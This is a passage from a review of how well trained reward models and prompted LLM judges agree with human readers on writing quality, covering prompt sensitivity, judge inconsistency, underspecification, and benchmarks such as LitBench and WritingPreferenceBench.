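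*TrustJudge* removes most of the ties by adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.70, a tie 0.10 and B 0.20 when story A comes first, but 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55 when story B comes first. The written verdicts disagree, so the usual method records a tie. The sums are 1.05 for A, 0.20 for a tie and 0.75 for B, so A wins. With this method, GPT-4o's contradictions in sets of four fell from 11.7% to 2.8%, and its agreement with the human-checked answers rose from 78.7% to 81.5%.

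Scores and comparisons from the same judge can also conflict. GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale disagreed with its own pairwise verdicts on 28.0% of pairs. The coarse scale accounts for part of this, because the count includes pairs where the judge gave both responses a 4 but preferred one when it saw them together. Probability-weighted scores on a 100-point scale lowered the figure to 22.6%. Training for an unrelated task can make the problem worse. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on 58.8% of pairs, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics weakened its ability to judge.

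A scalar reward model avoids all these contradictions by design, because it compares texts only by the difference between their scores. Readers as a group may not be so consistent. Suppose one reader ranks three stories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, so a reward model trained on them has to get at least one wrong.

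### The wording of the instructions

Scoring one text at a time removes the effect of text order, but a prompted judge's scores could still depend on the order and wording of its instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested seven judges at temperature zero with prompt edits that should not matter to a human reader. One version of each prompt had typos in five words, another had three extra line breaks, and a third replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms.

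The analysis borrows from exam research, where item response theory separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Each text j has a hidden quality θ_j, which is the same under every version of the prompt. Each version p has its own sharpness α_p and its own thresholds β_pk for reaching a score of k:

P(score ≥ k) = σ(α_p (θ_j − β_pk))

σ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula. For each version of the prompt, the researchers then measured how much hidden quality varied among texts that received the same score. This spread changes if typing errors make the judge lump good and bad texts together. They measure prompt consistency by dividing the standard deviation of the spread across versions by its mean, and they accept values up to 0.10. They also require that at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflect real differences between texts.

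No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o did best, meeting them on six of the fourteen text criteria, and Qwen3 30B met them on none. GPT-4o was steady when judging the fluency of summaries (0.06) but not when judging how engaging a dialogue was (0.52), and engagement is closer to the qualities that matter in a story.

More detailed instructions helped GPT-4o a great deal. Its figure for engagingness fell to 0.16 when the prompt explained the criterion at length, and to 0.06 when the model also reasoned before scoring. The same treatment made the smaller GPT-4o-mini worse, raising its figure from 0.20 to 0.39.

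The way a prompt presents the scores also matters. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) first noticed this while using a judge to score a financial assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt, the scores of unrelated answers changed. They then varied the list of score descriptions while keeping its meaning. The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses.

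| Change to the list of scores | GPT-4o | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 | 24% | 29% | 46% |
| Random order | 23% | 26% | 35% |
| Letters E to A instead of numbers | 18% | 25% | 31% |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 29% | 33% |

Some of these scores might have changed on an ordinary rerun, since temperature zero doesn't remove all noise. Most of the changes were small, and GPT-4o's scores moved by less than 0.3 points on average. Its correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the original list and between 0.56 and 0.59 with the altered ones, so it was about equally accurate under every version, but it was wrong about different texts. That is tolerable when ranking models by their average scores, but it is unfair to a writer whose story drops from a 4 to a 3 because of a Roman numeral.

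*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats this as another form of position bias, because a judge that picks a score from a list is choosing among options presented in some order. To correct for it, the paper rotates the list so that every score appears equally often in every position, then combines the results. This takes ten runs per story on a five-point scale.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found more stable verdicts in current models. It combined ten reasoning models with four scales and three levels of prompt detail to make 120 judges, then compared their ratings of how positive or how toxic a sentence was with people's ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average ratings were off by only 0.11 points. Changing the scale alone could move a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points, but a scale from −3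 to 3 caused most of that, probably because models treat zero as "neutral". Without that scale, the toxicity judges differed by only 0.07 points on average.

Ratings were less stable on the more subjective task. People agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 against 0.86), and changing a single design choice moved the average rating by more than 0.2 points in 28% of cases for toxicity and 3% for sentiment. Neither task is literary, but if the pattern holds, ratings of emotional effect should be more sensitive to the prompt than ratings of grammar.

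The study also included two trained toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective. They take no instructions, so a typing error or an odd scale in a prompt can't affect them. Their ratings were nevertheless much further from people's, 1.03 points too low for Detoxify and 0.82 for Perspective. Both output a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers rescaled to the seven-point scale, whereas a prompted judge is given a description of the scale. This conversion may explain part of the gap.

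### Judges that stop reading the instructions

Fine-tuned judges receive instructions, but these may have little effect on some judges' verdicts. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four open judges of that period (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus) and argued that training had turned them into classifiers for one task.

The researchers first gave the judges each other's tests. Prometheus had been trained to score single responses, and on its own test its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When asked to choose between two responses on JudgeLM's test, it was right 25% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 54% when the researchers had it score each response separately and compared the scores, so the unfamiliar format explained part of the failure, but GPT-4's accuracy was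 84%. All four trained judges had been trained on single-turn exchanges, and on two-turn conversations they scored 49% to 55%, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

In a test that matters more for subjective qualities, the researchers rewrote the prompts for Auto-J and Prometheus to ask about one aspect of a response, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, and compared the results with those from the original general prompts. In most of the tests the results were about the same. On factual errors in question answering, for example, Auto-J was right 58.3% of the time with the specific prompt and 59.6% with the general one. If a judge like this were told to ignore plot and grade only the style of a story, it might go on grading whatever it had learned to grade. When the researchers asked JudgeLM and PandaLM for reasoning before the verdict, both kept to their old format and gave none.

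Huang and colleagues tested the classifier argument by training three new judges on the same data. One was a language model that wrote its verdicts, one was the same model with a scoring layer in place of text, and one was DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of the size and can't write. They scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, so the ability to write added almost nothing. On Prometheus's test, their scores also correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other, but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

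These judges were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and each had trained on a narrow set of formats. In the later tests by Girrbach and colleagues, Prometheus-v2 still depended on one format, but the much larger Selene 70B did not, so the problem isn't inevitable.

A judge that ignores its instructions will look robust, because its verdicts stay the same when the instructions contain typing errors, synonyms or reordered lists. But they would also stay the same if the instructions changed from "grade the style" to "grade the plot", which ought to make a difference. A robustness test therefore needs to be paired with a second test that changes the meaning of the instructions and checks that the verdicts change too.

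### When the meaning changes

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built such a test for reward models, called Contrast Instructions, in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. Each item has two instructions that look alike but need different answers, along with a good answer to each. In one item, the first instruction asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the second asks for those in additive models. The reward model should score each instruction higher with its own answer than with the other instruction's answer.

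Reward models built on LLaMA 7B performed close to chance. Given one instruction and both answers, they scored the right answer higher 53.6% of the time. Given one answer and both instructions, they picked the right instruction 49.4% of the time. The human baseline, three of the paper's authors voting on 100 examples, was 82.8% and 81.7%. Two fixes, one that varied the training texts with synonyms and one that averaged in the scores of similar training examples, raised the models to only 57.3% and 54.1%.

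The result for matching instructions is partly a consequence of how reward models learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the Bradley-Terry loss can't distinguish a reward model r from any other of the form

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and C(x) is any amount that depends only on the prompt. Training always compares two responses to the same prompt, so C(x) cancels. Comparing one answer's score under two instructions therefore asks for something the model never had to learn. The 53.6% has no such excuse, since choosing between two responses to one prompt is exactly what these models trained to do.

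The models are old and small, and the tasks were question answering, translation, paraphrase and summarization. The weakness would still matter for fiction. If a model has mostly learned what good prose looks like, it may give a high score to a polished story that has nothing to do with the woman and the shopping list.

### Retrained copies

The three judges that Huang and colleagues trained on one dataset gave nearly the same verdicts despite their different designs, but only on texts like those in the dataset. To see what happens on texts less like the training data, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the sample of text it learns from. They then turned each one into a reward model five times, with five further seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task at each of three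 model sizes.

The copies were about equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on an assistant's replies, with a standard deviation across copies of less than one percentage point. But when the researchers had the copies choose the best of 16 new outputs from a language model, two copies with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

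Two copies choosing at random would differ 94% of the time, so these copies had clearly learned something in common. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because several of the 16 outputs were nearly as good as each other, but not all of it, because copies with other pretraining seeds gave the winning output a markedly lower reward than the copy that chose it. Copies that shared the choosing copy's pretraining rated the output higher than those with other seeds did, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the original language model rather than the preference training.

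This is called underspecification. Many different reward models fit the training preferences equally well, and a developer can't tell from accuracy on similar data which one they have. The differences appear on unfamiliar text, which a writing model produces more and more of as it is trained against one copy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the copies' rankings of the writing model's outputs diverged as this training went on.

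Combining five copies into one reward gave better results than a single copy, especially when the five had different pretraining seeds. The combined reward couldn't correct mistakes that all five made. Pretraining five language models is far beyond the budget of most people who want a grader for short stories.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) report large disagreements among ten reward models trained on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs. The variance of the ten rewards for a single response averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2-point gap between two stories predicts that 88% of readers will prefer the higher-scoring one. The gap between a preferred and a rejected response also varied from model to model, so the models differed by more than a constant.

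This is weaker evidence than it appears, because all ten share one language model, which the researchers froze while training a small scoring layer for each. With the language model fixed, the best scoring layer is essentially the same for all ten, so long enough training should make them converge. The researchers trained them for half a pass through the data, so some of the disagreement may come from the layers' random starting values.

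Prompted judges have a similar problem when a provider releases a new model or a developer switches to one. Yang and colleagues found that a newer or larger judge was not reliably better. Moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, but no step from one MiniMax release to the next made a significant difference on any of three pairwise datasets, and a different judge scored highest on each. Judges with similar accuracy can also give different verdicts. In another experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, judges had to decide whether answers to hard exam questions matched an answer key. Replacing only the model changed 4.1% of all verdicts on average, but 36.5% of those on the 47 most ambiguous answers.

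A developer who keeps a reward model's file can score the same story next year and get the same number, which a customer of a commercial judge can't count on once the provider withdraws the model. But retraining the reward model with a few thousand new labels produces a different grader, which may have the same test accuracy but rank unfamiliar stories differently. The developer can check for this by running the old and new versions on the same batch of recent stories and reading the ones on which they disagree.

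## Which agrees more often with readers about the quality of writing?

Trained graders agree with readers more often than prompted judges do when the test resembles their training data. On other kinds of writing, their advantage shrinks, and prompted judges sometimes do better. Three benchmarks provide evidence, but their main results conflict. Fein and colleagues built LitBench from readers' votes on Reddit stories. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five sets of comparisons, some judged by professional writers, into the Writing Quality Benchmark. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) built WritingPreferenceBench from paid annotators' scores of texts written by language models.

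| Benchmark | Texts | Source of the labels | Best trained grader | Best prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench (2,480 pairs) | Stories by people | Reddit votes | 78% | 73% |
| Writing Quality Benchmark (4,729 judgments) | Mostly by language models, some by people | Professional writers, website users, authors' reputations | 74% | 64% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English (1,200 pairs) | By language models | Paid annotators | 82% | 69% |
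| WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese (600 pairs) | By language models | Paid annotators | 73% | 63% |

The best trained grader is ahead in every row, but on WritingPreferenceBench, scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and prompted judges 53.9%, both close to chance.

### Votes on Reddit stories

LitBench takes its stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where one user posts a prompt, others answer with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with clearly more votes as better. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so it uses only pairs in which the winner was posted after the loser. It also balances the pairs for length, because the longer story had won 65% of the original pairs.

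A scalar reward model built on Llama 8B and trained on the benchmark's training set gave the more popular story the higher score 78% of the time. A generative reward model that wrote only the letter A or B did almost exactly as well. The ten prompted judges ranged from 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with DeepSeek-R1 at 71.0% and GPT-4.1 at 70.2%.

The test was reasonably fair to the prompted judges. The researchers wrote six prompts, tried them on 500 pairs from the training set and kept the best one for each family of models. Some prompts listed literary criteria such as imagery and tension, while others told the judge to pick the story that would get more votes on Reddit. The researchers also showed the judges each pair in both orders. With 2,480 pairs, the sampling error on each score is a little under one percentage point, so a gap of five points is very unlikely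 to be luck.

The effect of training is clearest within one model family. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with readers 58% of the time when prompted and 78% of the time after training, which put it ahead of much larger judges. Among the generative models that answered with only a letter, those with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as bigger ones, so a grader of this kind can run on very little compute.

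These models learned the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while many losing stories felt dry or confusing. They also trained a simple model on 32 features that software had extracted from the stories, and it predicted 61.2% of the choices in unseen pairs. In that model, introspection, dark humour and warm family relationships made a story more likely to win, while long passages of world-building and sustained first-person narration made it less likely. First-person narration had the largest effect of the features they list. A grader trained on these votes might well choose story B of the shopping-list pair because of its late surprise and lost mother.

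Votes also depend on when a story was posted and how well known its author is. Fein and colleagues don't report how often a single reader agrees with the votes, so it's unclear how close 78% is to the highest achievable agreement.

The LitBench paper tested the scalar reward model against the judgments of new readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model selected the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Then 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 workers judging each pair. They chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. An earlier version of the paper reports that workers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. It also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same test.

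This is a weak result for the trained model, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. A 56.4% preference corresponds to a gap of only 0.26 on the Bradley-Terry scale, about a third of the gap between stories A and B in the earlier example. The workers may have disagreed with each other, the 64 stories may have been very similar, or a model trained on stories by Reddit users may be less reliable on stories by GPT-4o.

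### Edits by professional writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their grader on LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers then improved. Each paragraph has quality scores from 1 to 10 for before and after editing. The grader learned from 1,000 of these examples to prefer the edited version and to predict both scores. The most accurate version, called the Writing Quality Reward Model, is built on ModernBERT-Large, a small model that can't generate text. It outperformed versions built on Llama 3.1 70B.

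The table shows how it did on the benchmark's five test sets, next to Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, and two prompted judges from OpenAI. The last column comes from Fein and colleagues, who ran their best LitBench model on the same sets.

| Test set | What it compares | Writing Quality Reward Model | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram | LitBench model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
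| Synthetic Mirror | Paragraphs by award-winning authors and machine imitations | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100% | 50.2% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and machine versions | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| LAMP | Machine-written paragraphs before and after editing | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% | 47.8% |
| Style Mimic | Paragraphs by award-winning authors and students' imitations | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 66.8% |
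| LM Arena | Chatbots' answers to creative writing requests | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% | 53.8% |
| Mean | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% | 53.1% |

Most of the prompted judges did worse than guessing or only slightly better. GPT-4o scored 40.9%, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 46.0% and OpenAI's o1 averaged 51.7%. Only the newer o3 was well above 50%.

GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, which is too low to result from guessing. It evidently distinguished the two kinds of paragraph but chose the imitation more than nine times out of ten. In one example from the paper, a language model chooses a machine-written paragraph over one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, and praises the machine's for its emotional depth. Adding five graded examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on this set to 39.5% and its mean score to 54.3%, but further examples didn't help.

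The benchmark's 4,729 judgments cover only 3,344 distinct pairs, because four of the five sets count every pair twice, once in each order. The mean gives each set equal weight, although Art or Artifice has 72 distinct pairs and LM Arena has 1,959. In Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic, which supply 30% of the judgments, the labels record the researchers' assumption that the award-winning author wrote the better paragraph, not a reader's comparison of the two texts. That assumption is probably right most of the time, but it makes those two sets a test of whether a grader can recognise the work of a famous author.

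### Did the trained model learn to spot machine prose?

Pangram estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, not how good the text is. Chakrabarty and colleagues used it as a grader by picking whichever text it rated less likely to be machine-written. It averaged 65.0%, slightly better than the best prompted judge. It was perfect on Synthetic Mirror, where one text is always human-written and always wins, but close to chance on Style Mimic and LM Arena, where both texts have the same kind of author. On part of this benchmark, then, a grader can do as well by detecting machine-written text as by judging literary quality.

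The Writing Quality Reward Model may also have partly learned to detect machine-written text. Every training pair consists of a machine-written paragraph and a version that a professional edited to remove clichés and needless explanations, so the better text is nearly always the less machine-like one. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way "doesn't fully know how to reward higher-quality human writing". For a later analysis, they added 180 human-written paragraphs to the training data. They gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every published paragraph by a creative writing student a 7.5, regardless of its individual quality.

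Detecting AI text can't explain all of the model's success. It beat Pangram by 16 points on LAMP and by 20 on Style Mimic, where people wrote both paragraphs. But on Style Mimic, training on edits gave it no advantage over other good graders. The model scored 67.3%, the LitBench model 66.8%, o3 67.5%, o1 68.7%, and GPT-4o with five examples 67.3%. These differences are within the sampling error, which is about four points for 150 distinct pairs.

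The trained model averages 10 points higher than o3 over all five sets, but much of that lead comes from the sets that suit it best. Without Synthetic Mirror, the trained model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%. Without LAMP as well, which comes from the same collection as the training data, the trained model averages 66.3% and o3 averages 70.8%. That last difference could be chance, because two of the three remaining sets contain few pairs, but these sets give no evidence that the trained model is better at judging unfamiliar writing.

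The reward model did better in a test with nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and versions of the same models trained on LAMP's edits produced 20 revisions of each draft. The writers then ranked the original draft, a random revision and the revision that the reward model scored highest. The top-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Overall, the writers' preferences agreed with the reward model's scores 66% of the time.

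Individual writers agreed with the reward model more often when its scores for two texts were further apart. They preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore send pairs with close scores to a person. Language models produced every text in the test, so recognising a human author couldn't have helped the reward model, though choosing the least machine-like revision might have. The revisions also resembled the edits it had trained on. No prompted judge ranked the same texts in this test, so the 66% doesn't show that training was necessary.

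### Machine-written texts without obvious errors

WritingPreferenceBench tries to exclude answers with mistakes that would make them easy to judge. Two creative writing instructors drafted requests in 51 categories, and 20 language models answered them. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 ("elementary") to 3 ("creative"). A pair of answers entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by a point or more.

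The texts are less literary than the aim suggests, since the categories include product manuals, cover letters and meeting minutes as well as fiction and poetry. Length is also not fully controlled. *Beyond Correctness* describes the pairs as matched for length, but in English the standard deviation of length was about three times as large for the preferred texts as for the rejected ones.

The paper's main claim is that reward models need to reason before they judge. The paper compares an accuracy of 81.8% for generative reward models with 52.7% for scalar ones. But the 81.8% is one generative model's score on the English pairs, while the 52.7% is an average over four scalar models and both languages.

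| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

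Averaged the same way, the three generative models score 64.6%. That is 12 points better than the scalar models but no better than the strongest prompted judges. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro averaged 65.6% over the two languages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 64.2%.

The choice of scalar models also weakens the comparison. NVIDIA built AceMath to grade mathematics, so its failure on essays and poems is weak evidence of how a scalar model trained on such writing would do. LitBench's scalar model, which was trained on stories, reached 78% on LitBench's own test. Even in this benchmark, not all scalar models failed, since RM-Mistral scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, far above chance.

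Some of the published numbers look wrong. AceMath and Skywork Gemma have the same English score in seven of the eight genre groups and differ by one point in the eighth. Their averages and standard deviations are also identical. Two models of different sizes and purposes are unlikely to produce such similar results, so one row may be a copying error.

The 81.8% also needs checking. In the table, that model scores 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, but the paper's text reports 64.5% as the best generative score in Chinese and, elsewhere, 62.5% as the accuracy of the top bilingual reward model. The model's 85.9% for English scriptwriting doesn't fit the 23 pairs implied by the other models' scores, since 19 correct answers would make 82.6% and 20 would make 87.0%. The overall result may still be sound, but it should be replicated before anyone uses it to choose a grader.

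Ying and colleagues also conclude that graders are wildly unstable across genres. Their most striking example is AceMath, which scored 61.5% on Chinese role-playing and 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But 18.2% is two correct answers out of 11, and nearly all the other scores for Chinese poetry are also multiples of one eleventh. The genre therefore seems to have about 11 pairs, although the paper gives a minimum of 20 for every category. For a grader that guesses on 11 pairs, the standard error is

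√(0.5 × 0.5 / 11) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points. Such a grader would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, and the study tested 21 models, so one score this low is no surprise. Chinese scriptwriting seems to have about 11 pairs as well, and Chinese role-playing about 13. Differences between these small genres are mostly noise.

### Trained graders on unfamiliar writing

The LitBench model's scores on the Writing Quality Benchmark show that a trained grader can agree with readers much less often when the type of writing changes. It agreed with readers on 78% of Reddit pairs, but on slightly less than half of the pairs in LAMP and in Art or Artifice. All its training stories were written by people, so it had not learned to judge whether a machine-written paragraph improves when an editor cuts its clichés. On Style Mimic, which uses human-written prose, it agreed with readers 67% of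 the time.

General-purpose reward models do no better on writing. Li and colleagues ran six public models of this kind on LitBench and on the LM Arena part of the Writing Quality Benchmark, which they call WQ-Arena. The last column gives the same models' scores on RM-Bench, a general test of chat, code, mathematics and safety.

| Public reward model | LitBench | WQ-Arena | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
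| UltraRM 13B | 69.8% | 59.1% | 57.2% |
| RM-R1 14B | 65.1% | 58.9% | 81.1% |
| UniRRM 14B | 63.1% | 56.8% | 82.7% |
| GRAM-R² 3B | 62.6% | 59.2% | 64.2% |
| GRAM-Qwen3 4B | 62.2% | 55.0% | 66.9% |
| CE-RM 4B | 57.4% | 52.8% | 79.5% |

A high score on a general test evidently doesn't predict good judgment of stories. UltraRM scored lowest of the six on RM-Bench but highest on LitBench. Chakrabarty and colleagues found a similar gap with a Skywork reward model, which scored 93% on the general benchmark RewardBench but averaged 60.5% on their own benchmark.

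All six public reward models also did worse on LitBench than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with only a prompt. Even Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller general model, scored 67.0% on LitBench and 59.6% on WQ-Arena without further training, ahead of five of the six reward models on the first test and all six on the second. A developer without labelled stories would therefore usually do better to prompt a strong general model than to download a reward model. Including a small share of stories in the training data is not enough to match a specialist either. When Li and colleagues trained Gemma by their own method, with LitBench supplying a tenth of the pairs, it reached 69.6% on LitBench, well short of the specialist's 78%.

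Nearly every grader scores low on the LM Arena pairs. The Writing Quality Reward Model scored 51.0%, the LitBench model 53.8% and o3 59.6%. Each label is a single vote by a website user. The users' requests included anything that a filter classed as creative writing, and they may have voted for the answer that best followed their request. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these votes are noisier than experts' judgments. If so, much of the gap between 60% and 100% is impossible for any grader to close.

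### Does reasoning first help?

The three studies seem to disagree most about whether a grader should reason before giving its verdict. Fein and colleagues found that reasoning hurt, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that training on written reasons helped, and Ying and colleagues credit reasoning for their best result.

The LitBench comparison is well controlled because the models were trained on the same pairs with and without reasoning. Training the generative reward model to reason before judging lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. The researchers suggest that reasoning adds noise to judgments about stories. Another possible cause is that the models learned to imitate rationales written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with readers only 70% of the time, and may have picked up its judgments as well. Accuracy fell most in the smaller models, perhaps because the rationales were harder for them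 to imitate.

On LitBench, the prompted judges' verdicts were right 14.8% more often when their explanations discussed the plot. Most other features of the explanations had almost no relation to accuracy.

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a similarly controlled test with Llama 3.1 70B, using rationales that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote after seeing examples by two professional writers. A version trained only to choose the better paragraph averaged 57.6% accuracy, and one also trained to write a rationale averaged 67.3%. The most accurate version, at 70.2%, received the rationales as part of its input during training and wrote none itself.

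Almost all the improvement from writing rationales came from two test sets. Accuracy rose by 12 points on Synthetic Mirror and by 30 on Art or Artifice, both of which include comparisons between human and machine writing. It rose by only one to three points on each of the other three sets. One sample rationale cites a paragraph's "overwrought metaphors" and "clichéd language", which are typical faults of machine prose. Training on such rationales may have taught Llama more about recognising machine prose than about judging the quality of writing in general.

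Reasons may help most when labels are scarce, which would explain why the two experiments had different results. Llama had 1,000 edited paragraphs to learn from, so an explanation of each choice would have added a lot of information. The LitBench models had more than 40,000 pairs, so they could have learned readers' tastes from the choices alone. Neither study varied the number of labels to test this, and the experiments also used different models and kinds of text.

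WritingPreferenceBench can't settle whether reasoning helps, because it compares finished models that differ in many ways besides whether they reason. All three of its generative models belong to the RM-R1 family and reason before choosing. Two of them have 7 billion parameters, yet one scored 56.8% in English and the other 81.8%. That 25-point difference is twice the average difference between the generative and scalar models, so something other than reasoning must explain most of it. The weaker of the two also scored lower than RM-Mistral, which doesn't reason.

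Among the prompted judges in the same study, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% without a special reasoning mode. How much reasoning helps a model judge writing seems to depend on what the model has learned to reason about.

### Newer prompted judges

The prompted judges in all three benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, so the published gaps may no longer hold. On the Writing Quality Benchmark, o3 scored 23 points higher than GPT-4o, more than twice the gap between o3 and the trained model. A similar improvement since then would have closed that gap, and LitBench's is smaller, at five points. But stronger models aren't always better judges of writing, as o3's poor result on WritingPreferenceBench shows.

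GPT-5, released later in 2025, had trouble with a related task. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked professional copy-editors whether news articles and short answers to search queries were "slop", meaning generic, low-quality text of the kind people associate with AI. They gave GPT-5 the same guide to the signs of slop as the editors. GPT-5 applied the label to 8% of the texts and the editors to about a third. Its agreement with them was no better than chance (kappa 0.01). The editors hardly agreed with each other either (kappas between −0.12 and 0.11). No grader could have agreed closely with all of them, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 has poor judgment.

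The editors agreed much more on which passages in the news articles were faulty. Between 64% and 80% of what one editor highlighted overlapped with another's highlights, depending on the pair. A trained model was better than the prompted one at finding these passages. The editors had also marked 32% of the text that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model marked, and the model found 30% of their highlights. GPT-5 stayed below 20% on both measures when given the full guide, even with five worked examples in its prompt.

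## What do translation, essay, creativity and research scoring show?

Machine translation, education and psychology had automated scorers, and human ratings to check them against, long before LLM judges existed. In these fields, training helps most when a scorer has thousands of human labels for the same narrow task. Prompted models have caught up with trained scorers in translation, where careful prompting now matters more than it did. Research proposals are the hardest to score because experts often disagree about them and few labels exist.

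### Translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest that compares automatic metrics' scores for translations with human ratings. Under the MQM protocol, annotators mark each error with a category and severity, and the marks add up to a score. Under ESA, a simpler protocol, annotators mark errors without categorising them, then score the translation from 0 to 100.

COMET and MetricX are trained metrics, which learn to predict such ratings. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's two entries that year. MetricX-25 adds a scoring layer to a language model, much like a scalar reward model, and GemSpanEval writes out the errors it finds. GEMBA is a prompted metric that gives a general model instructions based on those the annotators received. Its MQM version adds a few worked examples.

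Lavie and colleagues (2025) report no overall winner in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. Large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, where scoring errors on single passages partly cancel out. On single passages, standard metrics that compare each translation with a human one did better. Their advantage may come from having the human translation as well as from training.

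*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked entries in the main translation contest by combining trained metrics with two prompted judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. It kept both judges for all 30 language pairs because they agreed strongly with the other metrics. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The paper warns that trained metrics tend to agree with each other, and that developers may have tuned their translation systems to score well with prompted judges. Human ratings later replaced the automatic ranking.

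Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, made a closer comparison with better labels. They took 300 English passages from the 2024 and 2025 contests, each with two Russian translations, and had three professional linguists mark the errors in every translation. They used two linguists' marks as the standard and the third linguist's agreement with those marks as a human baseline. They also built a prompted grader, ORBIT, from the prompt designs that had worked best in their tests.

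| Grader | Picks the same better translation as the experts | Share of the experts' errors it finds | Share of its own marks that match the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 75.3% | 46.8% | 44.3% |
| ORBIT, three models combined | 69.3% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| Bilingual assessors without translation training | 68.0% | 39.3% | 47.1% |
| ORBIT, one call to GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 51.5% | 46.2% |
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.4 | 58.7% | 24.6% | 43.0% |
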